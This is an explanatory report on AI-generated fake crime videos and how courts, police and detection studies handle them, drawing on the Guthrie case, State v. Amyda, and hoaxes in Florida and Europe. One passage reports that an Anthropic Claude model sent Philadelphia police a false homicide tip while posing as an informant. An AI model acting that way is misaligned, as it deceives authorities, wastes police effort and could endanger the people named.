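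After February 10, people began making fakes from the genuine pictures. Users on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the suspect's mask. Gizmodo's *World's Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) explained that the face Grok produced was invented, because the recording contains no information about what is under the mask. One user had Grok add a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with Palestinians. An invented face could mislead tipsters now, and a defense lawyer or conspiracy theorist could use it later. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in 2025, people compared AI-"enhanced" security images with the man police had arrested and used the differences to argue for a conspiracy.

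### The Poynter experiment

Six days after the FBI released its video, Poynter published the experiment described earlier, in which a journalist used Sora to make a doorbell clip of a masked assailant similar to the one on Guthrie's porch. The experiment showed that one person could make such a clip in minutes without special equipment. It did not test whether viewers could tell the clip from the real one, and the article does not include the prompt or the number of attempts. Making a clip that matched Guthrie's own porch would have taken more care, but anyone who wants to try can now use the FBI's published stills as a reference.

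Poynter also asked Henk van Ess, who trains journalists to investigate images, how to judge suspicious video. He starts by asking where a clip first appeared and whether anyone can trace the original upload. Later he does a gut check, asking whether the timing or the story feels too convenient. A careful viewer relying on instinct could reasonably have rejected the Guthrie video, because officials had said the recording did not exist, and then it turned up on the tenth day of a famous case, showing what the public hoped to see.

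### Why investigators could trust the official clip

Investigators knew where the file had been, which was better evidence of its authenticity than instinct. The sheriff's department identified the source as a Nest camera at Guthrie's home, according to This Is Tucson, and the warrant had gone to the company that ran the camera's storage. A forger would have had to get a fake into Google's internal systems and attach it to Guthrie's camera before the engineers began looking. The scene also fits evidence independent of the video, including the missing camera and the time it disconnected.

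The public could not examine that route. People saw a copy on social media, and Patel's statement gave no hash or signature for checking the file, so they had to trust the FBI and the sheriff. That trust is reasonable here, since two agencies gave the same account and Google confirmed that it was helping, but an official source is not enough in general. The same Poynter article quotes a Star Tribune journalist who observed that the Department of Homeland Security had used AI to alter a photograph of a woman's arrest so that she appeared to be crying.

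Google's copy of the video did not settle when the man was recorded. In late February, news organizations reported that one of the FBI's pictures, which shows the man without a backpack, came from an earlier day. The sheriff's department called this speculation and said the images had no date or timestamp, but it did not explain how officials had dated the video to the morning of the kidnapping. If the reports are right, Google's leftover data included more than the camera's final event, as Fox News noted. The recovery is strong evidence of which camera recorded the man but weaker evidence of when. To establish the date, a prosecutor would need server logs or testimony from someone who understands how the engineers rebuilt the files.

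### Clips that owners hand over

Authorities asked Guthrie's neighbors to check their cameras, at one point for all of January. Google's recovery of her video doesn't make a neighbor's clip reliable. The neighbor might have trimmed it, mistaken the date or, in a rare case, faked it, and a detective who receives it by text lacks the assurance that came with the warrant.

She can ask the camera company for its copy and compare it with the neighbor's. If they match, she has good grounds to rely on the neighbor's version. If the company finds nothing, she has learned very little, because genuine recordings expire. Guthrie's other cameras were real and working, yet Google recovered only thumbnails from them after days of effort. With Ring's TAKE encryption, even leftover data of this kind would be unreadable after the first day.

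Few cases will receive this much help from a company's engineers. After an ordinary porch theft, a detective who asks too late will have only the neighbor's file, any surviving metadata, and the neighbor's account of where the file came from.

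## State v. Amyda and how courts admit video

A prosecutor does not have to prove that a neighbor's clip of a porch theft is genuine before showing it to jurors. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it claims, and most states have a nearly identical rule. In October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's version in *State v. Amyda*. Police had never traced the video's source, and the defendant argued that AI could have made it. The court upheld both the use of the video and the conviction.

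### The judge's question and the jury's

Under Rule 901(a), the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find it more likely than not that a clip is what the prosecution claims. If so, she should admit it even if she doubts it herself, and the jurors decide whether it is real. The defense can challenge the clip through cross-examination, its own expert and closing argument, and the prosecution must still prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

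Defendants have asked for a stricter test. In *State v. Talley*, a 2024 case about an enhanced Snapchat video, the defendant wanted the Iowa Court of Appeals to use one from *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal appeals decision. The McMillan test requires prosecutors to show, among other things, that the recording device worked, that its operator was competent and that nobody changed the recording. In its opinion, posted on the Iowa Courts website, the court noted that Iowa had declined to adopt that test as early as 1978. Iowa judges look instead for evidence that a recording is accurate and trustworthy, and the court quoted an earlier decision that "the foundational bar is low".

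The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975, when forging a film took skill, equipment and time. Their low standard for authentication did little harm then because few people could make a fake good enough to meet it.

The amount of evidence the prosecutor needs also depends on what she claims. If she claims a clip is a file from the defendant's phone, an officer who searched the phone can establish that. If she claims it shows the defendant on a certain porch at 9:40 p.m. on June 3, she needs evidence of the place, the date and the person. The place is usually easy to establish with home footage, but the date is harder, as the dispute over the FBI's pictures from Nancy Guthrie's porch showed.

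### What a witness can vouch for

The simplest way to authenticate a video is to call a witness who saw the event and can testify that the video shows it fairly and accurately. This works as well for a blurry copy sent by text as for the original file, because the witness compares the video with her memory.

Most doorbell owners, however, were not at the door when the camera recorded. An owner who was at work can testify that the camera is hers, that the picture shows her porch, and that she found the clip in her account under a certain date, downloaded it and sent it to the police. This links the clip to her camera, but she cannot say from memory that the man in the hood was there. The jury also has to trust her, since the person best able to authenticate a doorbell clip is often also best able to fake it.

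In *State v. Manning*, decided on October 3, 2025, the Iowa Supreme Court considered how much a witness must know about a video for a court to admit it. Manning had beaten a man in a gas station parking lot, knocking out teeth and fracturing his face. A police officer's body camera was running while he watched the store's surveillance video on a monitor. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the prosecution explained that the store had sent a detective the wrong time stamps for the original video, and that he noticed too late to get the right footage. Only the body camera's recording of the monitor was left.

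Manning objected that nobody had authenticated this copy and that the jury should have the original, but the trial judge let the jury see the copy. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial (Iowa Courts, *State of Iowa v. Terence Edward Manning Jr*, 2025) after concluding that neither the officer nor anyone else had properly vouched for the recording (Iowa Appeals, a blog about the state's higher courts). The Supreme Court unanimously restored the conviction. The officer could not vouch for the store's video, but the victim could describe the fight until he blacked out, so his testimony authenticated the video up to the moment he hit the ground for the second time (Justia, *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*).

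An officer who films a doorbell owner's phone screen with her body camera makes the same kind of copy. The image quality is poor, but the copy can be better evidence than a clip the owner texts later because it also shows the clip in the owner's account, with its date and neighboring events.

Maryland's highest court reached a similar result in *Mooney v. State* (2024), where a camera on the outside of a house had recorded a shooting. The victim testified about the footage, and the defense objected that he could not vouch for things that had happened out of his sight. The court upheld the use of the video, holding that circumstantial evidence can authenticate a video and that the judge should ask only whether a reasonable juror could find the video authentic. Under both decisions, a witness who saw part of an event can help get a recording before the jury, though in *Manning* the court tied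 the victim's testimony to the part he remembered.

### Recording systems and certificates

Often nobody saw the event that a video shows. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process that made it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". For a doorbell clip, a witness would explain how the camera and the company's servers record, log and store each event, and would testify that the owner cannot alter the stored copy. The jury can then trust the clip without an eyewitness, as long as it came from that system. If the prosecution has only a copy sent by text message, even an accurate description of the system doesn't authenticate it, because nobody has shown that the clip was ever stored there.

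Federal parties seldom use this method. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness. One of the 19 concerned a cell phone video of a laundromat's surveillance video, much like the copy in *Manning*. The count includes only disputes that ended in a written opinion, so it probably misses many cases in which a store manager or homeowner testified about a camera and nobody objected.

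The method is also harder to satisfy than the others. Rule 901(a) concerns whether an item is what someone claims, but whether a result is accurate is a question of reliability, which courts usually examine under the stricter rule for expert testimony. The essay describes an Eighth Circuit case in which the argument was about whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag was accurate. A defense lawyer could similarly press a doorbell owner about her camera's clock, which few owners could explain. For this reason, law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for repealing the provision behind this method. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules agreed in November 2025 that the provision was "an odd fit" but declined to drop it without studying how that would affect evidence from other machines.

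A certificate can stand in for the witness. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person sign a statement instead of coming to court, provided the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. The two rules cover different things:

- Rule 902(13) covers a record that an electronic system generated. An employee of a camera company might certify how its system recorded, timed and stored a clip. The certificate is good evidence that the company's servers received this file from this camera. It does not identify the person in the picture or exclude a scene that someone staged in front of the lens.
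- Rule 902(14) covers data that someone copied from a device, storage medium or file. The signer usually certifies that the copy and the source have the same hash. This shows that the copy is exact, and nothing about how the source came to exist.

A detective who receives an AI-generated clip by text can hash it, copy it and obtain a flawless certificate under Rule 902(14). But judges do reject certificates that leave out too much. According to the Texas Law Review essay, a federal court in New York refused to approve in advance the government's spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A federal court in Mississippi rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements because they did not address the system's accuracy. Whether Ring's records are self-authenticating, as the company assures police,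 therefore depends on what its certificate says about the particular camera and clip.

### The video in State v. Amyda

Prosecutors in *Amyda* had no eyewitness, known recording system or company certificate. They relied on distinctive characteristics, the principle that an item's contents, together with the circumstances, can show what it is. In home footage, these characteristics might be a house number, a cracked step, the owner's dog or a visitor's unusual jacket.

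*State v. Amyda* concerned a video that a woman received, not home security footage. It showed someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police could not find the device that had made the video or reconstruct the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), a technology lawyer's account of the decision, describes these facts and the arguments that followed.

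Before trial, Amyda asked the judge to exclude the video. He argued that the prosecution could not authenticate it without a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which generally requires a party to use the original recording to prove its contents. A duplicate is normally acceptable unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, and Amyda argued that modern AI raised that question about this copy. The trial judge disagreed, a jury convicted Amyda, and the Court of Appeals affirmed.

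The Supreme Court heard the case on September 9, 2026, and affirmed unanimously a month later in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to Iowa Appeals. The court held that circumstantial evidence was enough to authenticate the video under Iowa Rule 5.901. The woman's detailed testimony about the room, her body, her clothing and the man's hand could support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution claimed. The prosecution did not need a witness who had seen the abuse or operated the camera.

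The court rejected the best-evidence argument because Amyda's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. Brown writes that the court acknowledged the growing risk of convincing fabrications but did not consider speculation enough to raise a genuine question.

*Amyda* goes further than *Manning*. The victim in *Manning* remembered the parking lot fight and could check part of the recording against his memory, while the woman in *Amyda* had slept through the events and could confirm only the setting and the people. Other states' courts are free to disagree, though their rules resemble the one the Iowa court applied.

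A neighbor's porch clip would probably pass the same test if the owner recognized her porch steps and a witness recognized the visitor's jacket. But those identifications would be weaker evidence than the ones in *Amyda*. To fake that video, a forger would have needed to know the inside of a bedroom, a woman's clothes and body, and a man's tattoo. Anyone can photograph a porch from the street and give the picture to a video model.

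Facts outside the video are harder to fake than the scene it shows. A clip carries more weight if it matches a 911 call, a courier's delivery scan, or footage from a camera across the road that someone else controls. A prosecutor whose only sign that the video is real is a recognizable porch should look for such a match, even though a judge following *Amyda* might not require one.

### The same problem in Canada

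Canadian law has a similar starting point. Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires the party offering an electronic document to present evidence "capable of supporting" a finding that it is what it purports to be. In *R. v. Bulldog* (2015), the Alberta Court of Appeal explained that the prosecution must show that a video is a substantially accurate and fair representation of events. The defendants objected that the prosecution had not shown that a DVD copy of a prison's security footage was unaltered, and the court replied that other evidence of accuracy could be enough. That reasoning suits home footage, since converting a clip or trimming ten empty seconds from it changes the file but not the events it shows.

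An Ontario judge was stricter in *R. v. Andalib-Goortani* (2014), the prosecution of a Toronto police officer over an assault during the 2010 G20 summit. The prosecution wanted to use a photograph posted anonymously online. The file had lost its metadata and nobody knew who had taken the photograph, and the judge excluded it.

Amyda's lawyer could have said much the same about the video in his case, which also had no known maker and no digital history. The most important difference is that the Iowa prosecutors had a witness who could identify almost everything in the picture. An anonymous doorbell clip on a neighborhood page, with no owner to call as a witness, is closer to the Ontario photograph. A detective who finds such a clip online should trace the camera's owner as part of making it usable as evidence.

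### What the liar's dividend buys in court

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the liar's dividend, the benefit of passing genuine evidence off as fake. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, calls the courtroom version "synthetic doubt" and points out that the claim can be useful even if it convinces no one. It can delay a trial, force the other side to pay for experts, or reduce the weight a court gives to the recording. A lawyer can easily raise the objection against almost any image, but refuting it may require the original file, the device, platform records and a laboratory.

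*Amyda* removes most of that benefit. In Iowa, a lawyer who can say only that deepfakes exist will not keep a video out of evidence, and the prosecution does not have to hire an expert to respond. In the 2023 Tesla lawsuit, the judge tentatively ordered Elon Musk to testify about whether he had made the recorded statements in dispute. A criminal court cannot do the same to a defendant, who has a constitutional right to stay silent, so it has to judge the claim that a recording is fake by the other evidence.

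A strict rule against such videos would harm some crime victims. In a case like *Amyda*, the person who made the recording is the one most likely to control the device. If courts insisted on the original, they would reward him for destroying it, and a woman who had only the file she received could never use it. A burglary victim would face a similar but less severe problem if the camera company had deleted its copy on schedule.

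*Amyda* makes it hard for a defendant to challenge a clip that really is fake. Suppose a man's neighbor uses a photograph from social media to make a clip of him breaking a window, then texts it to the police. Under *Amyda*, the man needs evidence about that particular clip, and he can't get most of it. The neighbor has the camera and the account. The man's lawyer can send Ring a subpoena, but Ring releases video only in response to a search warrant, which only the government can seek. Ring's recording may also expire before the lawyer has read the police report. Police who never ask for the company's copy usually break no rule. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), even when police lose potentially useful evidence, they violate the Constitution only if they acted in bad faith.

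Money is another obstacle. Federal courts can pay for an expert when a defendant cannot afford one, but the defense lawyer has to show that the expert is necessary, which is hard to do before an expert has looked at the file. Even then, the expert may not be able to determine whether the video is real. In July 2026, Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known specialists in fake images, said that deepfakes were evading the detection tools he had built (Iowa Public Radio, *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026).

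The less anyone knows about a video's origin, the harder it is for the defense to meet the *Amyda* standard. Because the device was missing, Iowa's prosecutors did not have the file's history, and Amyda had nothing to examine for signs of manipulation. The court's reasoning works well against false claims that a video is fake, but when the claim is true, it relies on jurors, who may be poor at recognizing generated footage.

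The falsely accused man may have an alibi, phone location records, or proof that he shaved off the beard seen in the clip a month before it was supposedly recorded. He can call a neighbor to testify that the window was already broken. This evidence doesn't require laboratory analysis, and a judge should count it as a specific reason to doubt the video. But an innocent man who was home alone that night may have no such evidence.

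Dashti proposes a middle course for the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. The party offering a video would first give basic evidence of where it came from. The objecting party would then have to give a concrete reason for closer review, but would not have to prove that the video is fake. The judges would then order checks in proportion to the problem. Dashti wants the threshold for objecting to be low enough for a party without money or experts to meet, and argues that the burden of proof stays on the prosecution because the threshold only decides when closer review begins. A draft federal rule, 901(c), would also set a threshold for claims of AI fabrication.

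For home footage, the content of the closer look matters more than the exact threshold. A defendant who can point to a real gap, such as an unknown sender or an owner who will not produce the native file, should get access to evidence before anyone argues about excluding the clip. The judge could order the owner to export the native file and show the matching entry in her event log, and the prosecution could seek a warrant for the company's copy. These steps cost far less than a laboratory analysis. They would strengthen a genuine clip and expose a crude fraud like the neighbor's, unless he had staged the scene in front of his own camera. They have to happen soon after the arrest, before the company's copy expires.

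## Fake crime clips reported to police in Florida and the Netherlands

The fake clips and pictures that police have publicly described caused trouble long before any judge could rule on whether they were authentic. One sent a Florida deputy running to a parking lot, and others led police to fly a helicopter over Dutch homes. None was a forged doorbell recording, but a forger could use the same methods on a photograph of a porch.

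### The patrol car in Lake Mary

On March 24, 2026, a man told a deputy inside a store in Lake Mary, Florida, that several people had gotten into the deputy's marked patrol car outside. He showed the deputy a phone clip, about three seconds long, of two people entering the car. The deputy checked the car and found nothing disturbed or stolen, according to the Seminole County Sheriff's Office's *Lake Worth Man Arrested After Using AI-Generated Deepfake Video* (2026). WPTV's *Lake Worth Beach man facing charges for using AI video* adds that the two people in the clip were Black men. FOX 13's *Deepfake video that triggered real deputy response leads to arrest* describes four men in suits, but the sheriff's office, which investigated the clip, counted two.

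The store's cameras exposed the fake by showing that only the man himself had approached the car, with his phone out, just before he came inside. The South Florida Sun Sentinel reported this, and We Got This Covered's *Florida man fabricated an AI video of two Black men* repeated its account. When the deputy replayed the clip, he saw that the car's doors lacked the words "Seminole Sheriff". Once the two men were in the car, they were no longer visible through the windshield, and a rear door opened and closed by itself.

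The man offered the clip as proof of something he had just seen, and it did not imitate security camera footage. WFTV (2026) reported that AI had generated it from a photograph of the vehicle, which fits the store's footage of him approaching the car with his phone.

The condition of the car and the store's outdoor camera footage, neither of which the man controlled, showed that the clip was false. The visible errors in the clip were less dependable evidence, since a better generator could have copied the lettering accurately. If the clip had shown two men only trying the door handles, and the store had had no outdoor cameras, the deputy might never have been able to prove it false.

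Detectives identified the man as Alexis Martínez-Arizala, 22, who had posted about the encounter on social media. They had a signed arrest warrant by March 27. Police in San Juan, Puerto Rico, said that on April 6 he approached an officer in a fast-food restaurant there with a clip of someone stealing the officer's patrol car, then told the officer it was a prank. El Nuevo Día's *Subject with an arrest warrant in Florida was captured in San Juan* (2026) reported that municipal police and US Marshals arrested him two days later.

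The man charged in Florida faces two felonies, fabricating physical evidence and unlawful use of a two-way communication device, and two misdemeanors, making a false report of a crime and knowingly giving an officer false information about one. The sheriff's office listed a $7,000 bond. WPTV reported in April that he had not yet returned to Florida. News outlets have not reported a plea or verdict, so the charges remain allegations.

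West Palm Beach police had arrested Martínez-Arizala before, on November 30, 2025, after he showed a gas station clerk a fake clip of someone being dragged away. They charged him only with resisting an officer, because he would not give his address, according to WPTV's *Content creator accused of terrorizing shoppers with AI pranks arrested*. That autumn, Melanie Valentine, a shopper at a Home Depot in the city, said a man showed her a clip of someone driving off in her truck and urged her to come outside and help catch the thief. She told News 6 that the clip looked "very real" (*‘It was very real:’ Shopper targeted with A.I. deepfake video*, 2026).

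The two sets of charges differ mainly in whom he is accused of deceiving. Captain Roy Bevell of the West Palm Beach police said in News 6's *Law enforcement warns of ‘growing concern’ over A.I. pranks* (2026) that the shop stunts involved no demand for money and no police response, either of which could have made them criminal. Dave Aronberg, a former state attorney, told WPTV that no Florida law was "directly on point", so prosecutors had to be creative. The felony evidence charge may be harder to prove, because Florida's statute requires that the accused knew an investigation was under way or about to begin. A defense lawyer could argue that he wanted a reaction for TikTok, not an investigation. The false-report charges fit more easily, since the sheriff's office says he told a deputy about a crime that never happened.

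### Intruders who were never there

In a more common hoax, which began in the autumn of 2025, TikTok users texted relatives AI-generated pictures of a "homeless man" at the door, in the kitchen or in a bed, then posted the relatives' panicked reactions. Some relatives called the police. Agencies in Massachusetts, Michigan, New York and Wisconsin said that officers had answered multiple calls about these fake break-ins, according to Young's *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder* in The New York Times. Deputies in Jackson County, Oregon, answered several similar 911 calls, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Sheriff Warns Teens After AI ‘Homeless Man’ TikTok Prank*.

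DutchNews.nl's *Police say “homeless AI prank“ has led to dozens of call-outs* (2025) reported that Dutch police went out dozens of times after calls from worried parents whose children had sent them AI-generated clips of an intruder at home. At least twice, police searched the neighborhood by helicopter. An officer explained on TikTok that they used the helicopter because the man in the prank was said to have stolen things, which made it a burglary.

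Ireland's national police, the gardaí, said in October 2025 that the prank had already led to emergency deployments "on a number of occasions" (Her.ie, 2025). In England, a parent contacted Dorset Police believing a man was in the house with their daughter (PetaPixel, *‘AI Homeless Man’ Photo Trend on TikTok is Wasting Police Time*, 2025).

Few police forces have published figures. The Police Service of Northern Ireland found 48 call records in a keyword search on generative AI (*Generative AI*, 2026), and it said such reports had increased over 12 months. The count is only a rough guide to hoaxes, because the search misses calls whose notes never mention AI and can pick up calls about scams or other uses of the technology.

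On October 7, 2025, a Florida woman told police in St. Petersburg that a stranger had broken into her home, and she showed them a similar picture of him. In a second call, she said he had sexually battered her. Officers found no evidence of a crime, and a detective recognized the picture as part of the TikTok trend. Police then found the image in a deleted folder and concluded that ChatGPT had made it days before the alleged attack, according to Marcus in *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story*. She admitted lying and said she had been depressed and wanted attention. She pleaded no contest to making a false report and received probation and a fine.

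The best evidence in that case was the picture's date, which was days before the intruder supposedly arrived. Police could find the date because the picture was still on her device. If she had shown them a copy that someone else had texted her, they would have needed to trace the sender first.

### The Cat in the Hat sightings

In August 2026, a man in County Wexford, Ireland, posted that his child had seen someone dressed as the Cat in the Hat, "with a scary face". He told people to lock their doors and said he had reported the sighting to gardaí, the Irish police, according to IrishCentral. Others soon claimed sightings in Tipperary, Wicklow, Limerick and Dublin, mostly with screenshots of Snapchat pictures and videos. Some videos showed the figure chasing people with a knife or looking in at windows, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Cat in the Hat’ stalking Wexford residents is AI-generated,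 gardaí say*. Irish Legal News' *And finally… Seuss-pect* reported that gardaí explained that users were entering an AI prompt that placed the character in pictures of familiar places, and assured people that he had not been in their driveways.

Similar posts named Sheffield, Manchester, Cardiff, Blackpool and other places in England and Wales. These came closest of all the hoaxes to imitating home footage. The Indian news site Mathrubhumi noted that some clips were deliberately grainy and shaky, which made them look like security-camera recordings. Eastern Eye reported that British police advised people to check the source and look for confirmation on an official police account before sharing a post.

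By September the trend had reached the United States, where it involved real people in costume as well as generated images, according to FOX 5 DC's *Viral Cat in the Hat AI trend sparks safety warnings for schools* (2026). An automated news summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Generated 'Cat in the Hat' Threats Spark School Lockdowns and Arrests* (2026), describes threats that named real students and schools, followed by closures and arrests. This mix makes it risky for police to tell the public that the sightings are fake, because even if every picture they have seen is fake, the next caller may have a real person in costume outside the window.

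### What a false clip does to the first response

A dispatcher who hears that a stranger is in a house with a child has to send someone, even if the picture looks odd. The harm recorded at this stage is wasted work and fright. Examples include the Dutch helicopter flights and the Seminole County deputy shown in a widely viewed video with his hand on his holster.

Injury or death from such a picture remains hypothetical. Captain John Burke of the police in Salem, Massachusetts, told Young that if a relative reported an armed intruder, officers might confront an occupant who knew nothing about the call. James Copenhaver, a former sheriff's detective, told FOX 13 that if a bystander had been tying his shoe beside the patrol car in Lake Mary, the deputy would probably have put him on the ground at gunpoint. Because the clip showed two Black men, that risk would have been greater for Black bystanders.

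Burke compared the prank to swatting, a hoax emergency call made to send armed police to someone's home. In a case that involved no AI, a Los Angeles man received 20 years in federal prison for a call that led officers in Wichita, Kansas, to a house where they shot and killed an innocent man, the television station KERO reported.

The Wichita caller lied to the police himself, whereas the caller in the intruder prank is a frightened parent who believes the story, gives a real address and answers questions sincerely. A dispatcher trained to notice when a caller is acting would hear nothing wrong. The parent can sometimes end the emergency by phoning the prankster at home, but a prankster who wants a longer reaction may not pick up.

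Fakes can also make police slower to believe real victims. The St. Petersburg detective was right to recognize a trend, but police might now be just as suspicious of a woman with a genuine photograph of a disheveled man in her kitchen. Officers who go to the house and look for signs of entry can avoid both believing a fake and dismissing a real victim, though they will respond to some hoaxes.

### A generated face in a face search

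Police may try to identify a suspect from a recording. In April 2026, Miami-Dade detectives used surveillance video and facial recognition to identify a man suspected of taking a $39,500 watch from a flea-market booth, according to Local 10's *Miami-Dade deputies find watch thief* (2026). The software finds the face in a frame and converts it into a list of numbers describing it. It compares those numbers with those computed from photographs of known people, such as mugshots, and returns the closest candidates. An analyst or detective then decides whether any of them is the person in the video.

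That comparison does not test whether the face belongs to a real person. If a forger's clip showed an invented burglar, the search could return real people who resembled him. If the forger had copied the face from a neighbor's photograph, the search could correctly identify the face as the neighbor's. The second situation is more dangerous, because a detective who carefully compared the faces would become more confident. Both situations are hypothetical, and the known wrongful arrests involve errors by the software and the police, not generated faces.

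Those arrests show how little checking can follow a facial recognition match. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man whose arrest also cost him $45,000, one of a string of cases that combined faulty use of facial recognition with poor investigation. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), over another Florida arrest in a child-luring case, alleges that Jacksonville Beach police put a falsely matched man into a photo lineup and showed it to a witness who had not seen the crime.

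A lineup may not independently confirm the software's match. The software chooses a man because he looks like the person in the video, so a witness who has seen only the video is likely to choose him too. If the clip was generated, both choices would rest on a face that a forger had selected. A detective needs evidence that does not depend on resemblance, such as the man's phone location or a witness who was on the street.

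### Alibis, real and invented

In the Florida and Dutch hoaxes, people used fake clips to report crimes that never happened, but a suspect could also use one as an alibi for a real crime. Suppose someone breaks into a garage at 9:40 p.m., and the suspect later texts the detective a fake doorbell clip of himself bringing in a parcel across town at 9:38. He has photographs of his own face, clothes and porch to make it from, and the detective may have no reason to doubt the setting.

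Part of the damage would come from delay. If the detective crossed him off the list, she might stop asking his neighbors for video, and their recordings could expire before she returned to him. At trial he would need only to raise a reasonable doubt, even if the jurors were not convinced that the clip was real. But he would probably have to vouch for it under oath, and his camera's event log would have no matching entry. If he refused to export the native file, the detective would have a reason to look harder at his account, but the refusal would not prove the clip false, because people also refuse for privacy reasons.

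Genuine private video is also one of the few kinds of evidence that an accused person can produce at once, without a lawyer or a subpoena. In a June 2026 case, a woman in Polk County, Florida, told deputies that she was the victim of a dispute with her neighbor. According to the Polk County Sheriff's Office (2026), recordings and security video showed that the neighbor was the victim. He backed his car into his garage, and she ran in after him, stood in front of the door sensor so that he could not close the door, and threw a sandal and a can of WD-40 at his windshield. He stayed in the car until deputies came. They arrested her on charges that included burglary with assault and knowingly giving false information.

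Without the video, deputies would have had to weigh his word against hers, and she had already told them she was the victim. If police dismissed private footage because anyone can fake it, wrongly accused neighbors like him would lose the most, because a clip on their phone is often their only evidence. A detective who doubts a clip can ask for the original file the same day.

### When a fake reaches a charging decision

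A detective applying for an arrest warrant usually describes a clip in a sworn statement, with a sentence such as "video shows the suspect entering the garage". The judge may never watch the clip, and won't know that its metadata is missing or its sender is unknown unless the detective mentions it. The Jacksonville Beach complaint alleges a similar problem with genuine material. According to the complaint, the lead investigator left out readily verifiable evidence that pointed to the man's innocence, and the full facts would have changed the application.

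A woman in Naples, Florida, says she was charged because of a fake, though it was a text message and not a video. She was under an order not to contact her former boyfriend, and he accused her of breaking it by texting him. She told LaGrone, in *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, that the evidence consisted of screenshots and nobody could produce the original message. He denies making it up. She was cleared of all charges, but that does not establish that AI made the message. The case shows the risk of charging someone before looking for the original, and a detective who accepts a screen recording of a doorbell clip runs the same risk.

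William Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, told LaGrone that an innocent person could go to prison because of fabricated evidence. But like the Colorado scholar, he worried more that jurors would distrust genuine recordings.

### Which fakers the law can reach

Police can charge pranksters under false-report laws, and several cases have led to charges. Besides the St. Petersburg woman, two juveniles who used AI to report home invasions in Brown County, Ohio, within a day of each other face criminal charges, according to WCPO's *'Very concerning TikTok trend'*. Ohio made swatting a felony in 2023. Salem police warned that causing emergency services to respond to a nonexistent emergency can bring up to two and a half years in prison or a fine of up to $1,000.

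The wording of that warning matters because in most of the intruder calls, the caller was a deceived parent who had not knowingly lied. A law aimed only at people who make false reports might not apply to the child who sent the picture, while one that covers whoever causes the police response could. Requiring knowledge also protects a neighbor who forwards a fake clip in good faith. Police need to explain this protection clearly when they announce arrests, or honest people may stop sending video they cannot verify.

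It is less clear whether charges deter anyone. WPTV reported that after his November arrest, Martínez-Arizala told officers that people would "love his content more" because he was willing to get arrested. The San Juan stunt came ten days after the Florida warrant, although he may not have known about the warrant. Someone who wants an audience can use an arrest as content. Teenagers playing a trick on their parents have less to gain from a criminal record and may be easier to deter.

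All of these people were also easy to find. Martínez-Arizala posted his own stunts, the Ohio juveniles were local, and the St. Petersburg woman called from her home. But people abroad already make false crime videos about American cases, such as the fake Guthrie footage from pages linked to Vietnam. Someone who sends a clip from another country through an anonymous tip form is much harder to trace, because investigators would need records from the platform and then help from a foreign government. US extradition treaties generally require an offense that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, and Florida's misdemeanor false-report offenses carry a year at most. A felony charge might qualify, but few prosecutors would seek extradition over a hoax about a porch theft.

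Viviani (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that, in October 2026, police and Anthropic both said one of the company's AI models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip while posing as someone with information about an unsolved homicide. A law against knowingly false reports is little help against such a tip unless a prosecutor can find a person who intended it. Arresting more pranksters would not help a detective who receives an anonymous clip and has no camera owner to call. She should find independent evidence of the crime before she acts against anyone in the clip.

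## Tests of whether people and software can spot generated footage

Several studies released in 2026 tested either people's ability to spot generated video by watching closely or the ability of detection software to do so, and neither method worked well enough to settle a case. A detective with an anonymous clip therefore still needs independent evidence. None of the studies set out to test doorbell video, which would probably be harder for most of the software than the footage the researchers used.

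### Crisis footage and its imitations

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, ran the broadest of these tests. They gathered 675 public videos of wars, disasters, accidents and other events that a forger might want to fake, cut them into scenes, and had volunteers remove duplicates and unusable clips. Further trimming left 1,830 genuine clips averaging ten seconds.

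Google's Gemini model then wrote a description of each clip. The researchers gave the description and the clip's first frame to nine video generators, and each generated what happened next, as a forger might do with a photograph of a porch. Anyone can download four of the generators, and the other five are commercial services. The commercial services' safety filters blocked some requests, but the services returned 8,736 of the 9,150 clips requested. In all, the test contains 16,056 generated clips.

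The researchers encoded every clip in the same format and removed the sound so that software could not succeed just by recognizing the file type. The test is therefore a fair model of checking a clip that has lost its original encoding in a messaging app.

### What viewers notice

Twenty reviewers watched a mix of genuine and generated clips and labeled each one real, generated or uncertain, with three reviewers judging each clip. The reviewers recognized generated clips 60.3% of the time, but labeled genuine clips as generated 22.8% of the time.

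Reviewers' success depended heavily on the generator. They caught 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, a downloadable model, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, whose clips they labeled real more often than generated. ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, so the figure for its current model may be lower.

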